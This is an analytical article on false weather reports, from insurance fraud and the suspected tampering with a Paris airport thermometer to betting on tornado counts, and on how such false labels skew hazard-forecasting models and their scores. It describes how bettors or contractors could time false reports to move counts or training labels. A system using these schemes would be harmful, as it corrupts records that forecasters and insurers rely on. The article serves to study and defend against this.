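People can make false damage claims without tampering with weather instruments. The Colorado Sun describes a North Carolina case in which a tomato-growing couple and their associates collected $9 million from crop insurance between 1997 and 2001. They staged a hailstorm by throwing buckets of ice cubes into the fields, beat down the plants and photographed the result. Today they could produce the photographs with an image generator.

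Their claim would have been a bad label for a hail model. Researchers might still want to use claims, because a claim normally has an address, a date and a cost, and it can exist where no storm spotter was watching. Often the insurer has sent someone to look at the damage. But even honest claims have flaws. They cover only insured property, so hail on an empty field produces none, and the owner of a damaged roof may not notice for weeks and then guess which storm was responsible.

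It is hard to establish how common fraud is among these claims. McGovern and colleagues put it at about 10% of weather-related claims, citing a 2018 work by Sorge. They do not explain how that figure was derived, or whether a "fraudulent" claim means an invented loss or a real loss that was exaggerated.

A fraudulent claim gives a hail model a false label only if no hail fell at that location. Suppose a tenth of claims are fraudulent. If every fraudulent claimant had real hail damage and added an old leak to the bill, every claim would still mark a place where hail fell. If the fraudulent claims all came from places that had no hail, a tenth of the labels would be false. The first case is probably closer to the truth, because an insurer is more likely to pay for an exaggerated loss than for damage from a storm that nobody else noticed. Either way, 10% is not an estimate of the rate of false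 labels, and using it as one in an experiment would be a guess.

The agency that oversees the crop insurance programme estimated from a sample that it had overpaid $289 million in 2022, and its spokesperson told The Colorado Sun that the review had found no fraud-related errors. But a review of policies and payments could easily miss a case like the one in Colorado, where the policies were genuine and the payments correctly followed a false rainfall record.

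### Roofers who follow the hail

For homes, the best recent figure concerns dishonest contractors. *The Honest Roofer's Playbook for Post-Storm Trust* (Kern, 2026) reports that the National Insurance Crime Bureau, an industry body, saw a 38% rise in reported contractor fraud between 2023 and 2025. Reports could have risen because there was more fraud, more storm damage to repair, or more victims who knew where to complain. The bureau's annual awareness week, which 36 states now support, may have encouraged people to report. The increase does not measure what share of claims is false.

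Kern also lists the schemes the bureau sees most often, and only some of them could affect a hail record. Manufactured roof damage and falsified documents could, since they can create evidence of hail damage at a house that had none. Other schemes change only who gets the money or how much, such as abusing agreements in which homeowners sign over their insurance benefits to a contractor, or inflating the bill for drying out a wet house.

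Even when a claim is fraudulent, its location is often nearly right. Kern describes hail hitting a town on Wednesday and unfamiliar trucks circling its neighbourhoods by Friday. A contractor who dents a roof with a hammer has good reason to do it where hail fell, because the claim will look more credible there. The label "hail fell here" may therefore be true, or wrong by a few streets.

The harm therefore depends on how precise the model is meant to be. Flora, Varga and colleagues drew a 36-kilometre circle around each storm report, and at that scale a false claim two streets outside the real hail swath would make almost no difference. False claims would do more harm to a model meant to predict hail street by street. They would also do more harm to a model that predicts hailstone size or repair costs, because fraudulent claims exaggerate the damage even where the storm was real.

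### From a false claim to a storm report

McGovern and colleagues warn that insurance fraud contaminates storm-report databases. They infer this from motive, since people have more reason to report false weather as disasters become more expensive. The motive is real, but most claimants have no obvious need to contact the weather service.

A contractor who wants to support an insurance claim might submit a false weather report. To show that this happens, someone would have to match individual fraudulent claims with entries in the database of weather reports.

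If contractors do file false hail reports, they probably file them late. A hoaxer who wants to disrupt warnings has to report during the storm, but a contractor may not think of reporting hail until he sees the roof several days later. By then the report can't affect a warning, and after a week it would go only into Storm Data, whose published version omits the source. The false report could reach a training set without having misled a forecaster, and the researcher would have no simple way to exclude it. Comparing it with radar might not help much either, because the contractor picked a real storm.

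### When claims and storm reports confirm each other

Insurers have reason to check claims against storm reports, and researchers have reason to do the reverse. Each check makes sense by itself, but together they can be circular, because a claim accepted on the basis of a storm report can then be used to confirm the same report.

Suppose a roofer sends the weather service a false report of two-inch hail on a street and then persuades a homeowner there to file a claim. The insurer looks up the storm reports, finds the roofer's and pays. Later, a researcher checking whether the reports are reliable compares them with paid claims and finds a close match. The roofer was behind both the report and the claim, so the claim is not independent evidence that the hail fell.

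Checking claims against reports can also hide real storms. A farmer in a thinly populated county may have hail damage that nobody nearby reported. If the insurer refuses the claim because there is no report, the county has neither a report nor a paid claim, and a researcher comparing the two will find no hail in either record. Reports already cluster around towns and roads, so an insurer that relies on them would introduce the same bias into its claims data.

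Suspicion of fraud can also distort claims data. Alex Adekola, an independent insurance adjuster, told Kern that insurers examine everything a little harder in storm zones with a lot of fraud, so even good contractors spend extra time proving obvious damage. If some honest claimants give up or lose, paid claims in those areas will miss some real damage that they would have captured elsewhere, and a model trained on claims from both would not account for the difference.

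A researcher can reduce the problem by checking when each report arrived. A report that reached the weather service during the storm, before anyone had inspected a roof, is less likely to have been influenced by an insurance claim than one that arrived the following week. Radar data offer a more independent comparison, unless the insurer used the same data to decide which claims to pay.

### A thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

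Betting ties payment to a weather record more directly than insurance does, because a gambler needs no farm, roof or policy. On a prediction market, people buy contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Polymarket and Kalshi, two of the best-known exchanges, both offer weather contracts. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that trading in Kalshi's climate and weather category has grown 500% in a year and is on pace for $1.1 billion annually.

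Weather gambling is much older than online markets. By the early 1950s, Missouri had a law against lotteries based on the weather, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Online markets have made it possible to bet from anywhere on the reading of one particular instrument.

In April 2026, Polymarket used a temperature sensor at Paris's Charles de Gaulle airport to settle bets on the city's highest temperature each day. The reading suddenly rose by about 4°C on the evening of 6 April, and it jumped again on 15 April. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), a Bloomberg story, the temperature on the second day had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and was falling, as it normally would, when it jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes. The humidity dropped abruptly at about the same time.

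A brief false reading was enough because the contracts depended on the day's maximum. The spike on 15 April raised the maximum by 3.1°C but would have barely changed the daily average, since even five extra degrees for half an hour adds only about 0.1°C to it. The Colorado ranchers, whose insurance depended on total rainfall over two months, had to keep tampering for much longer and at many sites.

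Bettors placed roughly $1.4 million on the two contracts, each of which had more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract that month. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that one user won $14,000 on the first day and another won $20,000 on the second. Euronews (2026) puts the first day's profit at almost €30,000 and dates the second spike to 19 April. That date looks like a mistake, because the station's data show the spike on the 15th, and Polymarket switched to another airport on the 19th.

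Météo-France, the French weather service, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. In a statement to DL News, it cited "physical findings regarding one of our instruments" and an analysis of the sensor data. This evidence makes deliberate interference considerably more likely than a fault. The evidence about motive is suggestive but circumstantial, and consists mainly of the timing, the unusual betting volume and some large wins by new accounts. Members of a French weather forum speculated that someone had used a battery-powered hairdryer, but nobody has confirmed the method.

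Météo-France said the investigation was still going on at the end of August 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Kalshi Weather Odds Are Coming to a Weather App Near You* (2026).

Members of Infoclimat, a non-profit association of weather enthusiasts, flagged the first spike the same evening. Ruben Hallali, who runs a weather-data company in Paris, also alerted Météo-France. His company has clients at the airport and a financial reason to check readings there, because it certifies insurance that pays out automatically when a measurement passes a set level, much as the American rainfall policies do. He told Bloomberg that this work was why he had spotted the manipulation so fast.

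Pilots and air traffic controllers use the same station's readings for take-offs and landings, and Hallali warned that an error in the data could be dangerous.

### Betting on the number of tornadoes

The Paris bets depended on an official thermometer that someone had to reach in person, while contracts on tornado counts depend partly on the public's reports to the weather service.

Kalshi's *TORNADO* sets the rules for the exchange's monthly contracts, which pay $1 each if the Storm Prediction Center's preliminary count of US tornadoes is above or below a chosen level. Trading stops at 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on the last day of the month. The exchange takes the count at 10:00 the next morning and ignores later revisions. Kalshi (2026) projected that its June contract would pay out at 11:00 a.m. on 1 July.

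The Storm Prediction Center's *Monthly and Annual U.S. Tornado Summaries* (2026) defines the preliminary count as the count from all local storm reports. The "actual" count is based on Storm Data, and the centre advises against comparing the two. A person who bets on a high preliminary count could therefore try to raise it with a false tornado report. If that report persuades a forecaster to write a local storm report, the count may go up by one, and the contract will pay on that number even if a damage survey later finds no tornado.

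Whether a few false reports matter depends on the month. The preliminary tornado count for January 2026 was 23, so three invented tornadoes would have taken it above 25. In April 2025 the count was 352, and three more would have mattered only if the total had been just below the level in the contract. False reports also don't help someone who has bet on a low count, because they can't remove real tornadoes from it.

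The possible gain is modest. Kalshi's rules set a "position accountability level" of 25,000 contracts per member, the size at which an exchange can start questioning a trader. At $1 per contract, a winning position of that size would pay $25,000 before subtracting the purchase price. The reported winnings in Paris were in the same range.

Other contracts could be easier to influence. Brown (2025), in *Forecast Contracts for U.S. Severe Thunderstorms (Tornadoes, Wind, and Hail)*, introduced contracts from the brokerage Interactive Brokers that cover hail and high winds as well as tornadoes, both nationally and in single states. They too are based on the Storm Prediction Center's tables of storm reports. A single state has fewer events in a month than the whole country, so each false report makes up a larger share of the total. Hail is also harder to verify afterwards because it melts, while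 a tornado usually leaves a damage track that a survey team can inspect.

Brown compares the contracts to insurance that pays on an index. An insurer in Oklahoma, for example, could buy tornado contracts to offset claims in a bad year. He notes that a high count may not match the buyer's losses, but he treats the count itself as objective, which seems too generous because it depends on what people chose to report. The starting prices he describes come from a statistical model trained on past event counts for each region and period. False reports in those counts would directly affect the prices, although the effect of a few would be small compared with the natural variation from year to year. The country had 2,240 tornadoes in 2011 and 943 in 2013.

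Polymarket's contract on the 2026 tornado total appears to be better protected. According to a copy of its rules on Accrue, it uses monthly figures from the National Centers for Environmental Information, the federal climate archive, and settles after the December figures come out. By then, forecast offices will have had months to correct mistakes in the records of most of the year's tornadoes. But the first figure published decides the contract, even if the archive labels it preliminary, so a later correction would not change the result here either.

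Many people who understand tornadoes well enough to bet on them also know how to report one. Marketplace's *What the sordid history of weather gambling can teach us* (2026) features a Chicago-area forecaster and storm chaser who says he has earned almost $30,000 from such contracts. Nobody has accused him of wrongdoing, and his forecasting skill could explain his winnings. Still, forecasters trust storm chasers' reports more than most, and a chaser who had bet on the tornado count would have a conflict of interest that those forecasters could not see.

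Someone could bet on a tornado count and then file a false report to change it. The suspected tampering in Paris involved a thermometer, and showing that someone had manipulated a tornado count for a bet would require linking a false report and a bet to the same person.

### What the exchanges have done

Polymarket responded to the Paris case by moving the bets from the weather station at Charles de Gaulle to the one at Le Bourget, another airport near the city. The bets no longer depend on the suspect sensor, but a contract that depends on a single sensor has the same weakness at either airport.

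Kalshi's response is more substantial. In August 2026 it announced a partnership with The Weather Company, which runs The Weather Channel's app, to verify the outcomes of some of its weather contracts. Claims Journal reports that The Weather Company compares each reading with nearby stations and weather models, and screens out physically implausible values. This check would very probably have caught the Paris spikes, since a real rise of five degrees in 12 minutes should have appeared at other stations. It would have been less likely to detect the blocked gauges in Colorado, because thunderstorm rain is patchy and a dry gauge next to a wet one is ordinary.

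The Weather Company also draws on more than 400,000 personal weather stations. Across a city, there are enough stations to make it hard for one person to skew the combined readings. In a rural area with only two or three, however, the data again depends on trusting a few unsupervised members of the public. A check on temperature readings also does little to verify a tornado count, which has no neighbouring value to compare it with. Somebody would have to examine the individual tornado reports.

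The exchanges also restrict who may bet. Kalshi prohibits trading by employees of the agency that supplies the data, people with important non-public information, and anyone able to influence the outcome. The Department of Commerce has banned National Weather Service employees from investing in weather derivatives since May 2000, according to *Calls for tighter regulation of US National Weather Service*. The concern at that time was that staff might trade on forecasts before the public saw them.

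These rules fit a government employee better than a volunteer. Read literally, Kalshi's ban on people who can influence the outcome would cover every storm spotter in the country, and arguably anyone who can phone in a report. On its page for the June 2026 tornado contract, Kalshi mentions only agency employees and people with non-public information. A spotter who has just seen a tornado and not yet reported it might fall into the second group, but it is hard to see how Kalshi would find out. To catch someone who both bet and lied, investigators would need to compare the exchange's list of traders with the weather service's list of reporters, and no list of reporters exists for an anonymous app such as mPING.

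US law requires exchanges such as Kalshi and Polymarket to be able to detect and investigate breaches of their rules, and bars them from listing contracts that are susceptible to manipulation, according to Brattle's *The Challenges of Detecting Event Contract Manipulation* (2026). However, the exchanges certify their own contracts. In July 2026, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, objected to broad certifications that cover many possible contracts at once, according to Markets Media's *CFTC Advises on Self-Certification of Event Contract Series* (2026). Such certifications make it harder for the staff to tell whether an exchange has done the required analysis. For example, Kalshi's rules for tornado counts cover any month and any level from 0 to 10,000, although a few false reports are far more likely to decide a contract in a quiet January than in a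 busy May.

The simplest protection would be to settle tornado contracts on the final count, so that a false report would pay only if the weather service's later checks missed it. Traders could then wait more than a year to be paid. In mid-February 2026, the Storm Prediction Center still marked every monthly count for 2025 as preliminary, including January's.

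## How does a false report change what a model learns and how it is scored?

A false tornado report can win a bet by adding one to a count. In a training set, it changes the proportion of similar storms labeled "yes", and the size of that change depends on how many similar storms the set contains and how many already have that label.

### From a label to a probability

Most hazard models are classifiers. They take a description of a storm, such as its radar echo and the surrounding wind and humidity, and return the probability that it belongs to a class such as "produces severe hail". Training adjusts that probability by penalising wrong answers. One common penalty is the log loss, which Flora and colleagues used for the simplest of their 2020 models. If the model gives a probability p, the penalty is −log p when the label is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no".

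Suppose the training set holds n storms that look the same to the model, and k of them have a "yes" label. The total penalty for the group is

−k log p − (n − k) log(1 − p)

which is smallest when p = k/n. The best prediction for a storm of that kind is therefore the share of similar past storms with a "yes" label. Decision trees reach the same answer more directly. Each tree sorts the training storms into small groups, called leaves, and predicts the share of "yes" labels in the leaf where a new storm lands.

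A false hail report adds one to k, so the model predicts hail slightly more often for every storm that resembles the one the hoaxer picked. A suppressed event, such as rain that a blocked gauge failed to record, subtracts one from k.

The formula counts reports of hail rather than hail itself. *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment* (2026) gives an example of this problem from a model of weather-related power cuts. The rate of recorded outage events was 1.3% in the counties that reported most often and 4.6% in those that reported least, because utilities that rarely report tend to do so during incidents. Although nobody falsified reports, the model's probabilities are only comparable between counties with similar reporting habits.

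### Why rare hazards are easier to distort

If a model is trained on 1,000 similar storms, of which 20 produced severe hail, it learns a probability of 2%. Adding ten false reports, each attached to a different storm that had no hail, raises the number of recorded hailstorms to 30 and the learned probability to 3%, which is 1.5 times as high. If 500 of the storms had produced hail, the same number of false reports would raise the probability only from 50% to 51%.

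The rise is one percentage point in both cases, but people often act on rare hazards at low probabilities. A car dealer who moves vehicles under cover whenever the chance of hail passes 2.5% would move them for every storm of this type, although the real risk has not changed. Missing reports distort the rare case even more, since losing ten real ones would halve the learned probability, from 2% to 1%.

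Real hazard models mostly predict rare events. In the 2020 tornado model, for example, only 1.2% of the examples were positive. That figure is an average, and a strongly rotating storm is much more likely to produce a tornado. A few false reports would barely change the prediction for such a storm, but they would matter more for ordinary storms, which seldom produce one.

The example also assumes that all ten false reports went to the same kind of storm. If they were spread evenly over ten groups of 1,000, they would raise each group's probability from 2% to 2.1%.

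### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Label errors do least harm when they are equally likely to hit any storm. *Towards a New Understanding of the Training of Neural Networks* (2019) analyses this case. Call the chance that a true "no" becomes a "yes" γ₀, and the chance of the opposite error γ₁. A storm whose true probability of hail is p then receives a "yes" label with probability

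γ₀ + (1 − γ₀ − γ₁)p

As long as the two error rates add up to less than 1, the probability the model learns rises with the true probability p, so the model still ranks storms correctly by risk. Even if 49% of the labels in each class are wrong, a suitable model with enough data will make the same yes-or-no decisions as one trained on clean labels.

This result is of limited use for hazards, because forecasters need the probability as well as the ranking. If 1% of hail-free storms attract a false report and no real report goes missing, the model learns a probability of 1% for a storm with no chance of hail, and almost 3% for a storm with a 2% chance. The result also depends on plenty of data, which tornado researchers don't have.

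With less data, a flexible model may memorise a scattered false report instead of averaging it out. This depends partly on how finely the model can divide the training set. For forecasts starting within the first hour, the best random forest for hail in the 2020 study allowed a leaf to contain a single storm track. Such a tree can give one false report its own leaf and predict a 100% chance of hail for any storm that lands there. The best forest for tornadoes required at least ten tracks per leaf, so one false label among nine correct "no" labels would produce a prediction of about 10%. Averaging over many trees softens both effects, since each tree trains on a different random sample. A memorised error also does little damage elsewhere, because a new storm must closely resemble the old one to trigger it.

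In the 2026 model by Flora and colleagues, one false report can produce 200 or more wrongly labeled examples. Because these examples are nearly identical, requiring at least ten examples per leaf does little to stop the model from learning the small but consistent pattern they form.

Averaging over more data reduces random errors but not consistent ones. *Noisy Label Learning for Security Defects* (2022), a study of software flaws, distinguishes noise that is independent of the inputs from noise that varies with them, and considers the second kind more realistic. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) likewise argues that errors in recorded outcomes are often systematic, citing research on flood reporting in New York City. If false reports follow 1% of hail-free storms of a certain type, a model trained on 100,000 such storms will learn the inflated probability of hail with more confidence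 than one trained on 1,000.

Deliberate false reports can be designed to be systematic. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of data poisoning, distinguishes indiscriminate attacks, which are meant to increase a model's errors in general, from targeted attacks, which are meant to cause errors on particular cases. Someone who falsely reported hail in all kinds of weather would be making an indiscriminate attack, and a flexible model would average out or memorise much of it. If the false reports were only of hail from weak evening storms, the attack would be targeted, and the model would learn to expect hail from such storms.

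The survey also covers backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training inputs that later makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. A person who only files storm reports can't easily do this, because the inputs come from the radar and the weather model. That person can only choose which real weather gets the wrong label.

By this standard, the false reports that outlined Alabama on the mPING map were poorly placed to affect a model. Neither of the Warn-on-Forecast models takes location as an input, so neither could learn that Alabama's border is windy. Any report from outside a predicted storm track would also have had no effect on the 2020 model. If the reports had reached Storm Data, they could have labeled calm places as severe for the 2026 model, but a very large number of correctly labeled calm points would have outweighed them.

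### False reports inside real storms

A model can easily learn to tell a clear sky from a violent thunderstorm. Telling a storm that drops 0.9-inch hail from one that drops 1.1-inch hail is much harder, and the training set may contain few examples near the severe threshold. Suppose it has 100,000 calm grid points and 100 borderline storms, 30 of which produced severe hail. Ten false reports would raise the learned probability of severe hail by 0.01 percentage points if they fell on the calm points, but from 30% to 40% if they fell on the borderline storms. False reports therefore do the most damage near the threshold, which is where the hoaxer of 2007 placed them, by waiting for real storms and reporting hail barely large enough to count as severe.

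Honest mistakes also cluster among borderline storms, but they can be harmless there, as Ahfock and McLachlan (2021) show in *Harmless label noise and informative soft-labels in supervised classification*. If a storm of a certain type has a 30% chance of severe hail, and uncertain observers answer "yes" 30% of the time, many individual labels are wrong, but the share of "yes" labels is still 30% because the false "yes" labels balance the false "no" labels. Hoaxers nearly always add events, so they produce almost no false "no" labels to balance their false "yes" labels.

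Honest wind reports also fail this test, because people overestimate wind speeds. Edwards, Allen and Carbin (2018), in *Reliability and Climatological Impacts of Convective Wind Estimations*, examined 150,423 thunderstorm gusts recorded in the United States from 2006 to 2015, about 90% of which were estimates. The record has 54,229 estimated gusts of exactly 50 knots, the minimum for a severe gust, but only 366 of 51 knots, a drop that no weather could produce. For some of the 50-knot entries, offices assigned that value to reports of wind damage when nobody had judged the speed.

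The spike at 50 knots makes it important whether a model's labels count gusts of exactly that speed. If the labels require more than 50 knots, as those of Flora and colleagues do, this choice would determine the label for about 40% of the estimated gusts in that decade.

It is less clear how many of these labels are wrong. In an earlier wind-chamber experiment, 76 people judged a 60 mph wind to be about 75 mph. When Edwards and colleagues reduced every estimate accordingly, 93% of the estimated gusts fell below the severe threshold. That share is probably too high, because the correction treats estimates based on damage, such as a fallen tree, as though someone had felt the wind. Still, the finding that people overestimate gusts is well supported. Eos' *Humans misread wind speeds skewing a major hazards database* describes a separate comparison with instruments, in which people overestimated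 gusts by about a third even in windstorms without thunder or rain to frighten them.

*A machine learning approach to mitigate problems with estimated winds* (Gallus, Tirone and colleagues, 2023) gives a more moderate figure. Its model estimates the probability that a wind report came from severe wind. That probability averaged 57% for estimated 50-knot reports and 81% for measured ones. A measured 50-knot gust is severe by definition, so the model's probabilities are somewhat too low, and the true share of wrong labels among the estimates is probably nearer 30% than the 43% the model implies. Even 30% of the 54,229 reports would be about 16,000 wrong labels in ten years. With that many errors, a hoax like the one in 2007 would be noticeable only in a small group of storms.

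### How a false report can improve a score

Forecast verification sorts yes-or-no forecasts into groups. A hit is a forecast event that somebody reported, a false alarm is a forecast event that nobody reported, and a miss is a reported event that the forecast left out. Three scores follow from these counts:

- The hit rate, or probability of detection, is hits divided by hits plus misses.
- The false-alarm ratio is false alarms divided by hits plus false alarms.
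- The critical success index is hits divided by hits, misses and false alarms together. It ignores the many occasions when the forecast was "no" and nothing happened, which would otherwise make almost any forecast of a rare hazard look excellent.

Start with a model that has 60 hits, 40 false alarms and 30 misses, and add ten false reports.

| Record used for scoring | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Critical success index |
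|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No false reports | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Ten false reports where the model had forecast an event | 70 | 30 | 30 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Ten false reports where it had not | 60 | 40 | 40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The forecasts are the same in every row, but the model scores better in the second row because the record is less accurate. That row is also the more likely result of a plausible hoax, since a hoaxer who waits for threatening storms will usually report from places where a competent model has forecast a hazard.

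Random errors in the scoring data tend to make a model look worse. *Using Machine Learning for Discovery in Synoptic Survey Imaging* (2012) tested this with a classifier that separates real objects in telescope images from spurious ones, and found that wrong labels in the test set lowered the classifier's measured performance. A researcher who expects all bad labels to have this effect could miss the damage from false reports that make a model look better.

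According to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *NWS's Verification System for Severe and Hazardous Weather Forecasting Needs Modernization* (1998), a report verified an official warning only if the event occurred when the warning was issued or later. Suppose a hoaxer reports hail at 4:10 and a forecaster responds with a warning at 4:14. If nobody reports anything else, the false report lowers the office's score twice, because the invented hail counts as a miss and the warning counts as a false alarm. A second false report of hail at 4:20 would make the warning count as a success.

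Extra reports from a storm that already has one can also raise the hit rate. The National Severe Storms Laboratory compares a warning that adds one hit to an office's statistics with one that adds seven because more people reported. The weather service merges reports within 10 miles and 15 minutes of each other, but someone could still try to avoid this by spacing reports farther apart in distance or time. The false-alarm ratio would not change, because a warning needs only one report to count as correct.

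A handful of false reports would hardly affect a national score. The North Dakota Department of Water Resources' *Verified Weather Warnings* (2014) gives a US total of 18,550 severe thunderstorm and tornado warnings in one year, of which 9,908 were verified. Ten false reports could reduce the share of unverified warnings by 0.05 percentage points. For an office that issued 100 warnings, the same ten could reduce it by 10 percentage points. The department adds that many unverified warnings probably coincided with severe weather that nobody saw or reported, so a false report might accidentally make the record more accurate in those cases.

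Storm reports now help score AI weather models as well. *Extreme Weather Bench* (2026) counts hits and misses by comparing the reports with the area where a model predicted severe weather. It also spreads the reports over their surroundings with a bell-shaped curve to estimate where severe weather was likely, so a false report can affect the score well beyond its own location. The benchmark leaves wind reports out of this estimate because many come from downwind of the main storm region. Omitting them also helps because Tirone, Gallus and colleagues (2020), in *A Machine Learning Tool to Provide Probabilities*, consider them the least reliable part of the database.

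Using the same kind of report for training and scoring can hide a systematic error. If false reports raise an event's recorded frequency from a true 2% to 3% in both the training and the test data, the model will forecast 3%, the record will show 3%, and the forecasts will appear perfectly calibrated. Flora and colleagues trained and tested their models on different days, so a hoax confined to one day would change either what the models learned or how they were scored, but not both.

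Scoring a model against a second, independent record can expose an error that the training and test labels share. *Assessing the Impact of Biased Target Variables on Machine Learning Models* (2025) compares hail models trained and tested on storm reports with models trained and tested on radar estimates of hail size. These estimates are biased too, but false reports can't change them.

### When a warning produces its own evidence

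Forecasters and the public look harder for damage in areas that had a warning. The reports they find make the warning look justified and later become training labels for a model. This feedback can happen without hoaxes, and the best evidence for it comes from the early years of official scoring.

The National Weather Service began scoring its severe-storm warnings in 1979. *An Examination of the National Weather Service Severe Local Storm Warning Program* (Hales, 1987) compared the four years up to and including 1979 with the four years after. Severe thunderstorm reports rose by 86% nationally, an increase of more than 10,000, and by over 209% in Ohio. In Missouri, the Columbia office started contacting police and civil defence agencies after storms and trained more spotters. Reports from its counties rose by 330%, compared with 62% in the rest of the state.

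At Oklahoma City, staff began extensive surveys after storms in 1983:

| Year | Severe events recorded | Counties warned | Hit rate | False-alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 116 | 270 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| 1982 | 258 | 563 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 1983 | 499 | 551 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 1985 | 558 | 543 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Between 1982 and 1983 the number of counties warned barely changed, but the index more than doubled. Hales credits part of the long-term improvement to better science and equipment, and 1983 may simply have been a stormier year. But the staff called only counties they had warned. Those calls could turn a false alarm into a hit or add hits to an already correct warning, but they could not reveal a miss in a county without a warning.

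The practice was still common in the 1990s. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General found that offices made extra calls within 24 hours to warned counties that had sent no reports. Some forecasters asked whether the hail was the size of a dime, roughly the minimum needed to verify a warning at the time, and the inspectors objected that this was a leading question. Staff also told the inspectors that "other" offices changed the recorded times of events to fit their warnings. The inspectors believed that this sometimes happened but found no direct evidence, partly because forecasters threw away their original notes. They still judged the scores mostly valid. A hesitant "yes" to a leading question, though not a hoax, gives a warned county the same kind of doubtful label that a hoax would.

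More recent data still show signs of this pressure. Edwards and colleagues attribute the spike at 50 knots partly to the need to verify warnings. They also found that the mix of sources for wind reports changes abruptly at the boundaries between forecast offices' areas, even though storms do not follow those boundaries.

A model trained on such data could learn the forecasters' habits along with the weather. Suppose two types of storm are equally likely to produce hail, and the data cover 100 hailstorms of each type. Forecasters warn for 90 of the first type and 10 of the second. They receive reports of 70% of the hailstorms they warned for and 30% of the others. The record will contain 66 hailstorms of the first type and 34 of the second, so the model will rate the first type as almost twice as likely to produce hail. Forecasters who trust the model will have even less reason to warn for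 the second type, and will receive even fewer reports of its hail.

The effect of warnings on reports is well documented. The idea that those reports then bias a hazard model is an inference, though an experiment in another field supports it. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that crowds of labellers missed significantly more positive cases when 20% of cases were positive than when 50% were. Models trained on their labels showed much the same pattern of misses.

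A hoax could also affect the record through this feedback, even after someone deletes it. If a false report leads to a warning, staff may call people in the county and learn of marginal hail or a fallen branch. Those honest reports would stay in the record, though staff would never have heard about them without the hoax.

Hales proposed scoring offices separately on significant events, such as hail of at least 2 inches or gusts of at least 65 knots, which are more likely to be recorded even if no one looks for them. These made up 11 to 13% of severe events from 1982 to 1985. Offices would then find it harder to raise their scores by collecting marginal reports, but each false report of a significant event would carry more weight. The Denver office had seven significant events in 1984 and warned for all of them. One invented report of 2-inch hail outside a warning would have cut its hit rate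 from 100% to 88%.

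## How many false reports would it take to corrupt a model?

No published study appears to have added false reports to a hazard model's training data and measured how much worse the model performed. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could train one model on the existing reports and another on the same reports plus a known number of false ones. They could then score both against a record that a hoaxer could not have altered, such as radar estimates of hail.

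Until someone does this, the best evidence comes from other fields. Researchers have attacked a navigation app, a spam filter, several language models and systems that combine answers from a crowd. Their results help show how many liars it takes to overturn a combined answer and whether more honest data dilutes the lies, but not how much worse a hail forecast would become.

### Nine honest reports and one false one

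Suppose nine people honestly report hail of 2 cm and a tenth person falsely reports 7 cm. The mean rises to 2.5 cm. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, stays at 2 cm. The table shows what happens as more people send the same false report.

| False reports of 7 cm | Mean (cm) | Median (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
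| 9 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 7.0 |

Two false reports are enough to push the mean past 1 inch (2.54 cm), the US threshold for severe hail. One is enough if the reported size is large, since mPING accepts sizes up to 10 inches and a single 10-inch report would raise the mean to 4.3 cm. The median stays accurate until there are as many false reports as honest ones. Once the false reports outnumber the honest ones, the median equals the falsely reported size.

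The median is therefore a good defence in towns but a poor one in the countryside, where there may be only one honest report. In that case, a single false report moves the median to 4.5 cm, and two move it to 7 cm. Honest reports also vary more than in this example. If the nine honest sizes ranged from 1.5 to 2.5 cm, eight false reports could push the median to 2.5 cm without outnumbering the honest ones.

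Hazard models often don't average reports. In the 2026 Warn-on-Forecast study, a single report of large hail produced a "yes" label, however many neighbours reported small hail. One false report can therefore corrupt a label for a model trained this way, but it is harder to say how many corrupted labels it would take to change the model.

### A minority of liars in a crowd

Some systems try to improve on a mean or median by using truth discovery, which estimates the true value and each source's reliability together from conflicting reports. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) tested how well this method withstands people who lie strategically.

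They attacked two methods. The first, known as CRH, starts by trusting everyone equally and then repeats two steps. It estimates each value as a weighted average of the answers, and then gives each worker a new weight:

weight = log(total error of all workers ÷ this worker's error)

"Error" here means squared distance from the current estimates. A worker responsible for 1% of the total error gets a weight of 4.6, and one responsible for 10% gets 2.3. The second method, the Gaussian Truth Model, estimates how widely each worker's answers scatter and gives less influence to workers whose answers scatter more.

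The researchers used three datasets:

- **Synthetic:** 50,000 values for 4,000 items, generated for 500 imaginary workers.
- **Emotion:** 7,000 ratings by 38 people of how strongly 700 texts expressed an emotion, on a scale from −100 to 100.
- **Weather:** 936,989 temperature forecasts for 88 US cities, collected from three forecasting services and treated as the answers of 152 workers.

Despite its name, the weather dataset contains no reports from the public.

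The simulated attacker added fake workers, who were always a minority on each item it attacked. When they made up 10% of all workers on the emotion ratings, the CRH estimates moved by an average squared error of 93.69, or typically about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale.

This is a large effect for very few false answers. Each text had ten honest ratings, so a 10% attack added one false rating to each text it targeted. In a plain average of eleven ratings, the false one would have to differ from the honest average by about 106 points to cause a shift of that size. The fake workers' ratings therefore probably had more than equal weight.

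The fake workers could corrupt the results because they didn't lie all the time. Where they had little chance of changing the result, they stayed close to the majority, which earned them trust they could use elsewhere. In a test with 20% fake workers, the fakes ended up with higher weights than the honest workers. Fake workers who answered at random did little damage.

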